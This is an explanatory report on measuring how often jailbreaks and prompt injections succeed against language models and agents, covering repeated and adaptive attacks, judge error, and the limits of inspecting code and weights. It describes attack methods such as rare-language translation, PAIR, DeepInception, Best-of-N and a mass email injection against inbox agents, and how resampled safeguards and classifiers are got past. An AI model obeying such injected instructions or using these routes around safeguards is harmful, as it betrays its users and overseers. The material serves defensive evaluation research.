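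The two tests of Claude Opus 5 show why testers need both the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios broken. The success rate per attempt was almost the same in coding and computer use, but the attacker broke about a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 computer-use attempts succeeded, all in that one scenario, for a success rate there of roughly 7.5%. A developer could concentrate on that scenario, whereas the coding failures were spread over 13 scenarios. In both tests, the attacker was a system that improves with practice, so its attempts were not identical repeats.

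The share of attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios with at least one success can move in opposite directions. In the coding test, Anthropic added probes to Claude Mythos 5 that inspect tool output for injected instructions. The share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Both changes may be due to chance, but a reader who saw only one of them could conclude that the probes had clearly helped or clearly hurt.

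On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate against Claude Fable 5.1 was 0.7% after ten attempts and 1.0% after 15. After 15 attempts, the rate was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5, 6.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. These rates apply only to the attacks in the benchmark. The July system card reported 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts, but Gray Swan has since changed the selection of scenarios and attacks, and Anthropic has begun running the test with its general blocking classifiers on.

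### Attempts that are copies of each other

Counting attempts is misleading if they don't really differ. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found this problem in their own experiment. They sent a fixed prompt 100 times to a model at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, and the only variation came from how the server batched requests. Each response was genuine, so nothing looked wrong when they read them, but in effect they had made one attempt and copied it 100 times. They raised the temperature to 1 and reran the whole experiment.

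As a check, they recommend counting the distinct responses to each request and dividing by the number of attempts. After the correction, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main tests, so almost every response to a typical request was different. A low value is a warning but doesn't always indicate a mistake, because a safeguard that blocks a request may return the same stock refusal every time.

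Once the attempts do differ, a tester can calculate ASR@N for small N from a larger set of results. Suppose M attempts on one request include k successes. The chance that N attempts picked at random from the set include at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, the chance that ten of them include a success is about 19%. Zhang and colleagues average this value over all requests. The calculation works for any stored results, including copies, but it describes a real attacker only if the attempts differ as that attacker's would.

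### Safeguards that make a new decision each time

Zhang and colleagues then compared two kinds of safeguard, using 100 harmful behaviours with 100 attempts at each. SAGE, a published method, instructs the model to assess a request before answering it in the same response. Llama Guard 3 is a separate classifier that screens the request before the model sees it. The attack put each request into a fixed, unusual format, so every attempt at a given behaviour used the same prompt.

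On Gemma 2 9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of attempts and the classifier stopped 95.6%, so SAGE let through about one-twentieth as many. But when each of the 100 behaviours was attempted 100 times, SAGE let through at least one attempt for 12 behaviours, compared with 10 for the classifier.

About 20 of the 10,000 attempts against SAGE succeeded, spread across 12 behaviours. If every behaviour had the same 0.2% chance per attempt, the formula would predict about 18 broken behaviours, not far from the actual 12. About 440 attempts succeeded against the classifier, but on only 10 behaviours. If every behaviour had the same 4.4% chance per attempt, almost all 100 would have broken.

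The difference comes from where the safety decision is made. With SAGE, the model samples its safety assessment along with its answer, so a prompt that it refuses once may succeed on a later attempt. A fixed classifier always returns the same verdict on the same prompt, so repeating a blocked prompt does not help the attacker. To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues lowered the model's temperature from 1 to 0. They included SelfDefend, which asks a separate model at temperature 0 whether the request is harmful. The table shows how many of the 100 behaviours the attack broke at least once in 100 attempts.

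| Safeguard | Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 96 | 97 | 98 |
| None | 0 | 83 | 74 | 86 |
| SAGE | 1 | 59 | 12 | 17 |
| SAGE | 0 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| SelfDefend | 1 | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| SelfDefend | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |

Without sampling, SAGE failed on far fewer behaviours, while the results for SelfDefend and the unprotected models changed much less in proportion. This is good evidence that resampled decisions account for much of SAGE's weakness on these three models. The evidence is weaker for Llama 3.3 70B, where the number of failures fell from 25 to 14 with SAGE and from 18 to 15 with SelfDefend. The difference between those two drops could be due to chance. Lowering the temperature also changes how readily a model complies, so the experiment does not perfectly isolate the effect of sampling the decision.

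Zhang and colleagues advise developers to keep screening separate from answering and make it deterministic. But a fixed verdict protects only against repeats of the same prompt. When they varied the wording inside the attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the number of behaviours that got past Llama Guard 3 rose from 13 to 57. Each new wording gave the attacker another chance to find one that the classifier would accept. The researchers did not measure how often separate screening would block harmless requests or slow the system down.

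Some of the failures were also not very harmful. In an earlier round on Gemma 2 9B, the attack broke 15 behaviours under SAGE, but only one produced a response with enough specific detail to be useful. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack broke 67 behaviours, and 24 produced a useful response.

A different safeguard, SemanticSmooth, made each attempt less likely to succeed but did little to reduce the chance of eventual success. It has the model answer several paraphrases of the request and takes a majority vote. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, it cut the share of successful attempts from about 50% to 33%, but the number of behaviours broken within 100 attempts fell by only two to four. A test with one attempt per request would therefore show about a third fewer successful attacks, even though a persistent attacker could still break nearly as many behaviours as before.

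### Attackers who learn from their failures

An attacker who revises the prompt after each failure changes p from one attempt to the next, so risk can grow faster than the formula predicts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports that in a test of seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, the original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. An attacker who could adapt the injections over up to 64 attempts succeeded on many more tasks against every agent. The prediction in the table assumes 64 independent attempts at the original success rate.

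| Agent | Original injection | Predicted for 64 attempts | Up to 64 adaptive attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 78.81% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95.41% |

If failure probabilities were fixed, only sampling error could push the success rate above the predicted one. The results for GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 are far above it, so revising the injections must have raised the chance of success. The result for Claude Sonnet 5 is below it, but adaptation may still have helped. Many of its tasks may have had almost no chance of failure with the original injection, and plain repetition would then have achieved much less than 73%.

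The success rate also depended on the attack's goal. Against Claude Sonnet 5, adaptive injections succeeded on 40.57% of tasks when they tried only to change the agent's answer, and on 7.90% when they required the agent to change something in an application.

Feedback does not always help the attacker. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an attacking model that received the history of its earlier attempts, including whether each had got past a monitor and jailbroken the target. The researchers ran the attack 20 times on each of 100 requests, then used each request's first-turn success rate to calculate how well independent repeats would do. In early experiments with up to ten turns, independent repeats of the first turn would have done better overall than the adaptive attack at every length. The attacker may have kept refining a poor approach instead of starting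 again. Testers should therefore compare an adaptive attack with the same number of independent repeats to see whether feedback helped.

### Rate limits and account bans

Real attackers can't make unlimited attempts, since providers limit how many requests an account can send and ban accounts that misuse the service. Anthropic calls its own tests, which allow 200 attempts per scenario, deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are targeting and risk detection each time they try again.

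Bans do reduce the risk, and a small extension of the formula shows by how much. Suppose that after each unsuccessful attack the provider bans the account with probability b. The attacker either succeeds at once, with probability p, or fails and avoids a ban, with probability (1 − p)(1 − b), and is then back at the start. If P is the chance of success before a ban, then P = p + (1 − p)(1 − b)P, which gives

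P = p / (p + b − pb)

With p = 1% and b = 5%, P is about 17%, whereas without bans the attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually. But an attacker with ten such accounts has about an 84% chance of succeeding with at least one if the provider doesn't link them. A fixed limit on attempts per account has the same weakness. With a limit of ten, the chance of success is 9.6% for an attacker with one account and 63% for an attacker with ten.

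Many attacks also need few attempts. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate on the Gray Swan attacks was already 33.6% after ten attempts. On the Claude and GPT models that Hughes and colleagues tested, between 53% and 71% of the jailbreaks found within 10,000 attempts came in the first 100. On GPT-4o, making 100 attempts at every request in the set cost $9. Limits on attempts are most useful when p is so low that an attacker would need thousands of attempts, so they work best alongside safeguards that lower p. They can't protect an open model that the attacker runs on their own computer.

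Limits on the attacker's account also do little to prevent prompt injection, because the attempts come from other people's agents. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends an email with a hidden instruction to a thousand inboxes. Each agent that summarises its user's inbox then makes one attempt on the attacker's behalf. An injection that always works would compromise all of these agents. In the benchmark, the success rate against Claude Fable 5.1 on one attempt was 0.1%. At that rate, the attacker would compromise one agent in the thousand on average and would have a 63% chance of compromising at least one. Each user would see only one email, so the defender would have to notice the pattern across inboxes and block the message before most of the agents had read it.

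## How much of the measured variation comes from the evaluator?

All of these success rates depend on a judge, which can be noisy or biased. A noisy judge labels the same response differently on different runs. A biased judge makes the same kind of mistake every time, so its results can be stable but wrong.

A false positive is a safe response that the judge labels as a failure, and a false negative is a real failure that it misses. Let α be the true share of responses that are failures, TPR the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. As Chouldechova and colleagues show, the judge will on average report

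reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems each fail on half of all attempts, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. The measured failure rates are nevertheless 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because the judge makes different errors on each. It detects 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe responses, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. Such differences also occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models.

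### False positives over many attempts

ASR@N counts an attack as successful if the judge flags at least one of N responses, so each additional safe response adds another chance of a false success. If all N responses are safe and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − (1 − FPR)^N, where FPR is the judge's false-positive rate. With an FPR of 1%, 100 safe responses give a 63% chance of a reported success. The formula has the same form as the one for real failures, so the judge's errors alone can produce a rising ASR@N curve.

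In practice, a judge's errors are not fully independent. A judge that correctly labels a stock refusal once will usually do so every time. It is more likely to mislabel unusual responses, which are more common at high temperatures and with randomly altered prompts.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) checked how many reported successes were real. The researchers ran five attacks against four open models. People then labelled 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged as harmful, and found that only 1,437, or about 22%, were harmful. The paper gives that percentage for the harmless group, but its counts show the reverse. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which samples many altered prompts, had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that people had confirmed as harmful.

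That correction is rough, because a request with several flagged responses is more likely to include a real failure than a request with one. Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise testers to keep sampling after the first flagged response. If 22% of flagged responses are real failures and the errors are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one of ten flagged responses is a real failure. Reading the flagged responses, as Hughes and colleagues did, is more reliable.

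The paper's title refers to a second test, in which four other judges labelled an equal mix of harmful and harmless responses from the same collection. Their average accuracy was below 60%, when guessing would give 50%. The collection contained few obvious refusals, because one judge had already flagged every response in it as harmful. The result therefore shows that judges are poor at sorting difficult cases, but it doesn't show how often they mislabel responses in general.

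### How accurate judges are on ordinary test sets

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges on two sets of human-labelled responses, the first with 400 responses and the second with 330. Five of the judges used the same underlying language model, so the differences between them came mainly from their instructions and procedures. JADES, which divides the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, performed best. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The same researchers created JADES and the first set, but JADES also performed best on the second.

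StrongREJECT, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the response is, came second. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, did much worse. More than a third of the responses it labeled successful in the second set were unsuccessful. A structured rubric therefore seems to help, but even a false-positive rate of 3.9% gives a 45% chance of at least one false success among 15 safe responses.

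Some judges mainly make the opposite mistake and miss successful attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, compared its judge with human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts against frontier models. The judge wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the unsuccessful attempts but missed 23.6% of the successful ones, and 33% of the successful ones in biology. It scores compliance, relevance and harmful detail, and counts an attempt as successful only if all three scores pass a threshold. This makes false positives rare but causes the judge to miss more successful attacks.

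With these error rates, a true failure rate of 50% would appear as 39%, and a true rate of 1% would appear as 3%. The same judge can make a weak model look safer than it is and a strong model look less safe. The figures may differ in ordinary use because Timm and colleagues chose much of their sample to contain equal numbers of judged successes and failures.

Judging an agent is difficult partly because it may read a malicious instruction without acting on it. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) describes two hand checks of judges that assessed agents' actions. The judges agreed with the reviewers on 94% of sampled cases in one check and 98% in the other. In every error, the judge recorded a success when the required effect had not occurred.

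### Different judges and different questions

The choice of judge can reverse a ranking of attacks. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests per model, and judged the results in three ways. The first, keyword matching, counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second uses a trained classifier to give each response a risk score. The third uses the language model Qwen3-30B to apply the StrongREJECT rubric. The table gives average success rates across the three models for four of the attacks.

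| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting by a second model) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fictional scenes) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The translation attack, which puts the request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, ranked first of the eight under keyword matching and last under the rubric. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna 7B's final responses, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it doesn't help the attacker.

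No method was always the strictest. The classifier gave DeepInception a success rate of zero, while the rubric judge gave it 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure the rubric judge's accuracy in this setting, so its figures can't be used to check the other methods. The methods also did not always score the same response. When an attack produced several responses, keyword matching counted a success if any one of them qualified, while the classifier scored only the one that a separate model chose.

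Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates may not be comparable, either because they measure different things or because they measure the same thing poorly. Their comparison of one response with the best of 392, discussed earlier, is an example of the first problem. Part of the gap between 96.0% and 2.7% is another example. Keyword matching measures whether the model avoided a refusal phrase, while the rubric measures whether it gave specific and convincing help, so a more accurate keyword rule would not close that part of the gap. But 96.0% is a poor measurement if it is read as the share of requests that produced useful help.

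Poor test requests can also make a measurement unreliable. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI providers' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they found that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline and answering two would be acceptable. Even if a judge correctly labeled every response to such requests as an answer or a refusal, the resulting rate would be a poor measure of safety.

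### Different verdicts on the same response

To study noise, Monteuuis and colleagues asked judges for several verdicts. The strict standard mentioned earlier, under which all k verdicts must be "harmful", is a metric they call Consistency for Attack Success:

CAS(k) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

Each r is 1 for a harmful verdict and 0 for a safe one. The ASR is the average of these scores over all prompts. With k = 1 it is the ordinary ASR, and adding verdicts cannot raise it.

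They applied it to the four attacks and five open models from their temperature tests, using two judges, the 1B and 8B versions of Llama Guard 3. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one cut the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points across the 11 combinations they ran. The drop disappeared when the judge ran at temperature 0, so the judge's own sampling must have caused it. The largest effect of the target model's temperature was similar, at 18 points.

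The result at temperature 0 also suggests that all ten verdicts were on the same stored response. If the target model had written a new response each time, its sampling would probably have caused some drop as well. Used this way, the metric measures the judge's consistency rather than how reliably the prompt breaks the model.

Monteuuis and colleagues treat the drop of 12 to 24 points as the amount by which the usual single-verdict ASR is overstated, but the drop alone doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth. Suppose a judge labels a harmful response correctly 90% of the time. A single verdict misses it 10% of the time, while a rule that requires ten harmful verdicts misses it 65% of the time. Requiring unanimity reduces false positives but adds false negatives. A majority vote would reduce the noise without adding these false negatives, though it wouldn't correct a judge that is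 usually wrong about a response.

The paper reports the effect of judge temperature inconsistently. According to its introduction, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 inflates the single-verdict ASR by up to 54 points, but its results section reports that the same change lowers the ASR by 15 to 54 points. The largest drop, from 86% to 32%, is for Crescendo with ten verdicts. The decrease is more plausible, because a noisier judge is less likely to give ten identical verdicts.

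The size of these effects is also uncertain. The results section refers to ten prompts, while an appendix calculates confidence intervals for 1,000. Ten prompts and five random seeds would give 50 runs, and chance could then move a rate near 50% by about 14 points in either direction. The fact that the drop disappears at temperature 0 is better evidence than its exact size.

Other studies have found less noise. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen compared the labels that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave to pairs of word-for-word identical responses. The two labels differed for 0.44% of the pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for models that handle images and text, reports that scores changed very little when its judge evaluated the same outputs three times.

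Noise is greater when the judge's decision is close. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models choose the better of two good answers to ordinary tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for the task. The judges were perfectly consistent on about a third of the tasks and close to random on a few. Sampling did not cause all the variation, because the order of the two answers also changed between repeats and one of the judges tended to favour whichever came first. Temperature 0 reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it.

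### Noise within a judge and differences between judges

Averaging over many responses partly cancels out random noise, but not a judge's strictness. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated how much each source contributed to the uncertainty of an average safety score. Three judge models labelled 141 stored responses from four chatbots. Differences involving the judges accounted for about 73% of the variance in the average, and differences between the responses for about 21%. Repeated runs and the judges' temperature setting contributed almost nothing.

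The calculation behind the 73% used fixed responses, so it left out variation from the chatbots' own sampling and doesn't give the judge's share of all variation in a safety test. The demonstration is also small, with only 141 responses. It still shows why running one judge many times can give a precise but misleading figure.

The wording of a judge's instructions can also matter more than the judge's temperature. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges of agents' tool calls, found that changing the temperature moved one judge's agreement score by at most 0.6 points, while changing the format of its instructions moved the score by more than 5 points in one comparison. The small effect of temperature doesn't prove that each verdict was stable, because individual labels can change in opposite directions and leave the average almost the same.

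Combining several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found requests where their four judges almost always agreed with one another but not with the human labels.

### How to separate the sources

A tester can measure judge noise by storing the responses and having the same judge score each one several times. Any disagreement among the scores for the same response must then come from the judge. To measure variation in the model, the tester keeps the judge and its settings fixed and generates new responses to the same prompt.

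Comparing the two results shows how much of the variation is judge noise. Suppose two verdicts on the same response disagree 3% of the time, while verdicts on two different responses to the same prompt disagree 12% of the time. For yes-or-no labels, the first rate divided by the second is the share of the variance that comes from judge noise, here a quarter. The rest comes from differences between the responses. Some of that may still be judge error, because harmless changes in wording can change a judge's verdict.

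Keeping only the responses on which two judges agree does not show how much of the variation comes from the judges. When Larsen applied this filter to two models, the share of prompts with changing labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against reading the difference as judge noise, because the filter keeps errors that both judges make and may remove borderline responses that reflect real variation in the model's behavior.

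Finding bias in the judge requires people to label a sample of responses. The sample should include responses the judge passed as well as those it flagged, so that reviewers can find failures it missed. Human labels are imperfect too. Two reviewers labelled a fifth of the sample used by Timm and colleagues, and their agreement was 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The tester can then use the judge's measured error rates to correct its results, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

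α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Correcting for the error rates that Timm and colleagues found changes a reported failure rate of 20% to 24%, and a reported rate of 3% to 0.9%. In the second case, if the judge's false-positive rate were 3% instead of 2.3%, the corrected failure rate would be zero. The confidence interval therefore has to include the uncertainty in both the judge's error rates and the test. When failures are rare, reading every flagged response and a sample of the others is safer.

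A judge's error rates may differ from one model to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises testers to justify sharing a hand-labelled sample between models, because a judge that is more accurate on one model than another can create a false difference between them. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack.

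## Why can exploitability not be settled by inspecting code, prompts and weights?

The measurements so far all come from running a model and judging what it produces. Security teams also check ordinary software by static analysis, which means examining a system without running it. For an application built on a language model, static analysis covers the code, configuration, prompts and weights, and it shows how much damage a failure could do. It can't show how likely a failure is, and for today's models it can't rule one out.

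### What static analysis finds

Take an assistant that reads a user's email, searches a customer database and sends replies. A reviewer who has only its source code and configuration can find several kinds of weakness:

- The assistant may have excessive permissions, such as a database account that can delete customers when it only needs to look them up.
- Untrusted text may be able to reach a dangerous tool. Anyone can send the user an email, and the program puts that email into the context from which the model chooses its next tool call.
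- The program may handle outputs unsafely, for example by running whatever database command the model writes.
- It may expose secrets, such as a password in the system prompt that the model could repeat.

Taint analysis is a common way to find dangerous paths through a program. It marks data from an untrusted source, follows it through the code, and warns if the data reaches a sensitive operation without passing a check. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) lists flaws of this type that earlier researchers found in agents, including code injection, SQL injection and path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder.

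Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, a guide from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, rates AI models as effective at finding local problems such as passwords left in code or outdated libraries. The models are less reliable when the evidence is spread out. If untrusted data enters at line 10 and the program makes it safe at line 500, the model may lose track of the second step and report a flaw that isn't there.

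Fixing such weaknesses limits the harm from a failure. Suppose two versions of the email assistant use the same model and both obey an injected instruction on 5% of attempts, but one can delete customer records and the other can only read them. The worst outcome is a lost database with the first and leaked records with the second. No email can make the second assistant delete anything as long as the database enforces its permissions.

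To follow data through a function, taint analysis needs to know which inputs affect the output, and it normally gets this from the function's code. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sightline* that no code describes what a model does with its prompt. Existing tools therefore either stop tracking data at the model, which misses every path through it, or treat the whole output as untrusted whenever any input is. The second option misses none of these paths but produces false warnings when the untrusted input doesn't affect the output. In model calls from 2,103 families of open-source projects, 12% to 14% of the pieces of text that programs inserted into prompts had no visible effect on the output.

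Guessing from the code doesn't work well either. In a test described in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026), GPT-5.5 predicted whether inserted text would pass through a model to a dangerous operation. It had the source code, the prompt template and even that model's output. Its F1 score was 50% out of a possible 100%. F1 combines the share of warnings that were right with the share of real paths found.

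Xu and colleagues built a more accurate tool, but it works on a recorded call, after the model has responded, because the same text may affect one response and not another. A path from an email to the output is also not enough to show an exploit, because a summary of an email should depend on the email.

### Why nobody can read the failure probability off the system

The argument that inspection cannot settle exploitability has four premises. One is that a model's behaviour lies in learned weights, not in rules that a person can read. With ordinary software, reading the code is often enough to predict what the program will do. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) gives two nearly identical programs for computing factorials, one in OCaml and one in Haskell. For the factorial of 30, the Haskell program gives the correct 33-digit answer and the OCaml program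 gives an incorrect 18-digit one. A programmer who knows that OCaml stores ordinary integers in a fixed number of bits can predict the error without running the program.

Model weights also describe a calculation exactly, so anyone who has them can work out the response to a given context, but doing so means running the model. No known group among the billions of weights forms a rule about weapons that a reviewer could check for gaps. The hidden-state probes described earlier detect signals connected with refusal, but researchers found those signals by running models on examples.

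Language models also receive instructions and data through one channel, with no equivalent of the parameterised queries that stop SQL injection. A prompt template can put markers around an email and include an instruction to treat the contents as data, but nothing enforces the markers, so a reviewer who finds them in the template still can't confirm that they work.

The model's mathematics also provides no boundary between text that can affect the output and text that can't. Attention is the operation by which a language model combines information from different tokens. Xu and colleagues prove that a small change in one piece of text can affect the output only through the attention that later positions give that text, so zero attention would rule out this kind of influence. In practice, however, every inserted piece of text gets some attention, and they also prove that text with very little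 attention can still decide the output.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) adds that models are useful partly because of this openness to the input. People want models to interpret unfamiliar instructions and arguments, so strictly limiting what may influence a model would also limit what it can do.

The reviewer also doesn't know the full context state in advance. The system prompt and the list of tools may be available before deployment, but the emails, retrieved documents, stored memories and earlier turns are not. These can considerably change the odds that an attack succeeds, as the tests of documents, memory and conversation history showed. The parts that were available can also change later. Czarniak warns that the supplier of a third-party tool may silently update it with malicious components, and concludes that static controls can't deal with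 behaviour after deployment.

The remaining premise is that there are too many possible inputs to test them all. With 100,000 possible tokens at each of 1,000 positions, there are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5000, possible inputs. A computer testing a billion inputs per second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10^26. Most of the 10^5000 are gibberish, but allowing only ten plausible tokens at each position still leaves 10^1000. Ignoring the gibberish would also be unsafe, because the strings that GCG adds to a request often look like nonsense.

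Engineers can prove that a circuit for adding two 64-bit numbers is correct, even though it has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs, because the same reasoning applies to every digit. Nobody knows of a comparable structure in a language model's weights that would let a single argument cover a large group of prompts, so the number of prompts is an obstacle to a proof.

Inspecting the code shows that, under plain sampling, a model has some chance of giving a harmful response to any prompt, because the softmax formula gives every token a probability above zero. Greedy decoding or a top-p cut-off can make particular responses impossible, but which ones depends on the token scores and therefore on the context. A security team needs to know how likely failure is, and the decoding code is the same whether the probability is one in a hundred or one in 10^30.

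### What the decidability theorems prove

These premises describe a practical difficulty, which better tools might overcome. But for some safety rules, theorems about computation show that no inspection procedure can always be right. A question is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and answers it correctly for every input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop, is undecidable.

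The same limit applies to harmful behaviour. No checker can always determine from a program's text whether the program will ever perform a forbidden action, because such a checker could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To find out whether any given program stops, we could write a second program that runs the first in isolation and performs the forbidden action if, and only if, the first stops. The checker's answer for the second program would then show whether the first one stops.

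*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote. The code is short and readable, and the program passed every trial run of up to a million steps, but neither fact proves it safe.

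Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the argument to almost any question about what programs compute. If a property depends only on the results a program returns, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Amer and colleagues prove a version for the actions a program performs, because a program can do harm without ever returning a result. They also cite Hamlen and colleagues, who showed that static analysis can exactly enforce a property of programs only if the property is decidable.

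The main theorem of Amer and colleagues, published in November 2026, applies this reasoning to language models. A policy is a fixed set of forbidden outputs. A guard is an algorithm that sees the prompt and the output and either blocks the output or lets it pass, and it is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and no permitted one. The theorem assumes that the model can produce every finite string, given a suitable prompt and random seed. On that assumption,

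an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable

An algorithm that decides the policy can serve as an exact guard. Conversely, an exact guard could be used to decide the policy. To check whether a given string is forbidden, someone could try prompts and seeds in a fixed order until the model produces the string, which must happen eventually because the model can produce every string. The guard's verdict on that prompt and string is then the answer.

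Any guard for an undecidable policy therefore makes infinitely many errors. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections and obtain an exact guard. A guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. Using another language model as the guard doesn't help, because it is an algorithm too.

The wording of a policy determines which side of the line it falls on, as these cases from Amer and colleagues show.

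| Policy | Is exact enforcement possible? |
|---|---|
| Block any output that contains a phrase on a fixed list | Yes, by searching the text |
| Block any program that performs a forbidden action within a set number of steps | Yes, by running it for that many steps |
| Block any program that would ever perform a forbidden action | No |
| Block every false statement of arithmetic and no true one | No |
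| Stop a running program just before it performs a forbidden action | Yes, if the monitor sees every action and can stop it |

### What the theorems leave open

The theorem's main assumption, that a model can produce every finite string, doesn't hold for real models because they stop at a maximum length. With a length limit, the set of forbidden outputs is finite, so a table with the right verdict for each string could in principle serve as an exact guard. But the table could need 10^5000 entries for outputs of up to 1,000 tokens, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can fill in the tables for every length limit.

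Kang and Kim (2026) note in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* that any computer with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, so in principle someone could check them all. For one gigabyte of memory, 2^n has about 2.4 billion digits. The practical obstacle for a real system is therefore the amount of computation required, not undecidability.

Pérez-Acle proves that a checker can always decide whether a program obeys a rule covering only its first T steps, but any checker that is always correct must take nearly T steps on some programs. Inspecting those programs saves almost no computation compared with running them.

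A similar result holds for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies an idealised transformer that accepts or rejects strings. It proves that determining whether the transformer accepts at least one string requires, in the worst case, memory that grows exponentially with the transformer's size. This problem resembles determining whether any prompt makes a model fail.

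Bergsträßer and colleagues base their proof on specially constructed transformers that count to enormous numbers, and the shortest string that one of them accepts can be far longer than any real context window. We can infer little from this about how hard it is to check a trained chatbot on prompts of limited length. They suggest looking for kinds of transformers that can't encode such counters and may be easier to verify.

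The theorems also set no minimum on a guard's average error, because a guard can be wrong on infinitely many strings that almost never occur. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any fixed distribution of outputs, some guard blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks an arbitrarily small share of ordinary outputs. This guard allows only a long but finite list of permitted outputs. The proof shows that such a list exists but doesn't show that anyone can write it.

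Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs likewise suggest that the hard cases are rare unless someone constructs them. But attackers do construct them, so a low average error rate is weak evidence of security. If one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, who gets a forbidden output past the guard 5% of the time, then at least one use in 20,000 ends in a failure, even when the guard makes no mistakes on ordinary traffic.

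### How far formal verification has got

Undecidability rules out a procedure that works for every program, but not a proof about a particular one. Kang and Kim describe the usual method, which is to find a property that is true when the program starts, stays true after every step, and makes a violation impossible. Such a proof covers every input without testing any. Engineers have verified compilers and an operating-system kernel this way.

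A common way to verify a neural network is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a unit outputs 2x − y, where x is between 0.9 and 1.1 and y is between 0.4 and 0.6. The output must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. If a violation requires an output above 2, this one calculation rules it out for infinitely many inputs. The verifier repeats the process layer by layer, but the ranges tend to become too wide to prove anything. The verifier may then have to split the inputs into smaller groups and start again, which can take a very long time.

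An annual competition indicates the current scale. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,618 verification problems on which 13 tools competed. The table lists some of the networks.

| Network's task | Parameters | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 |
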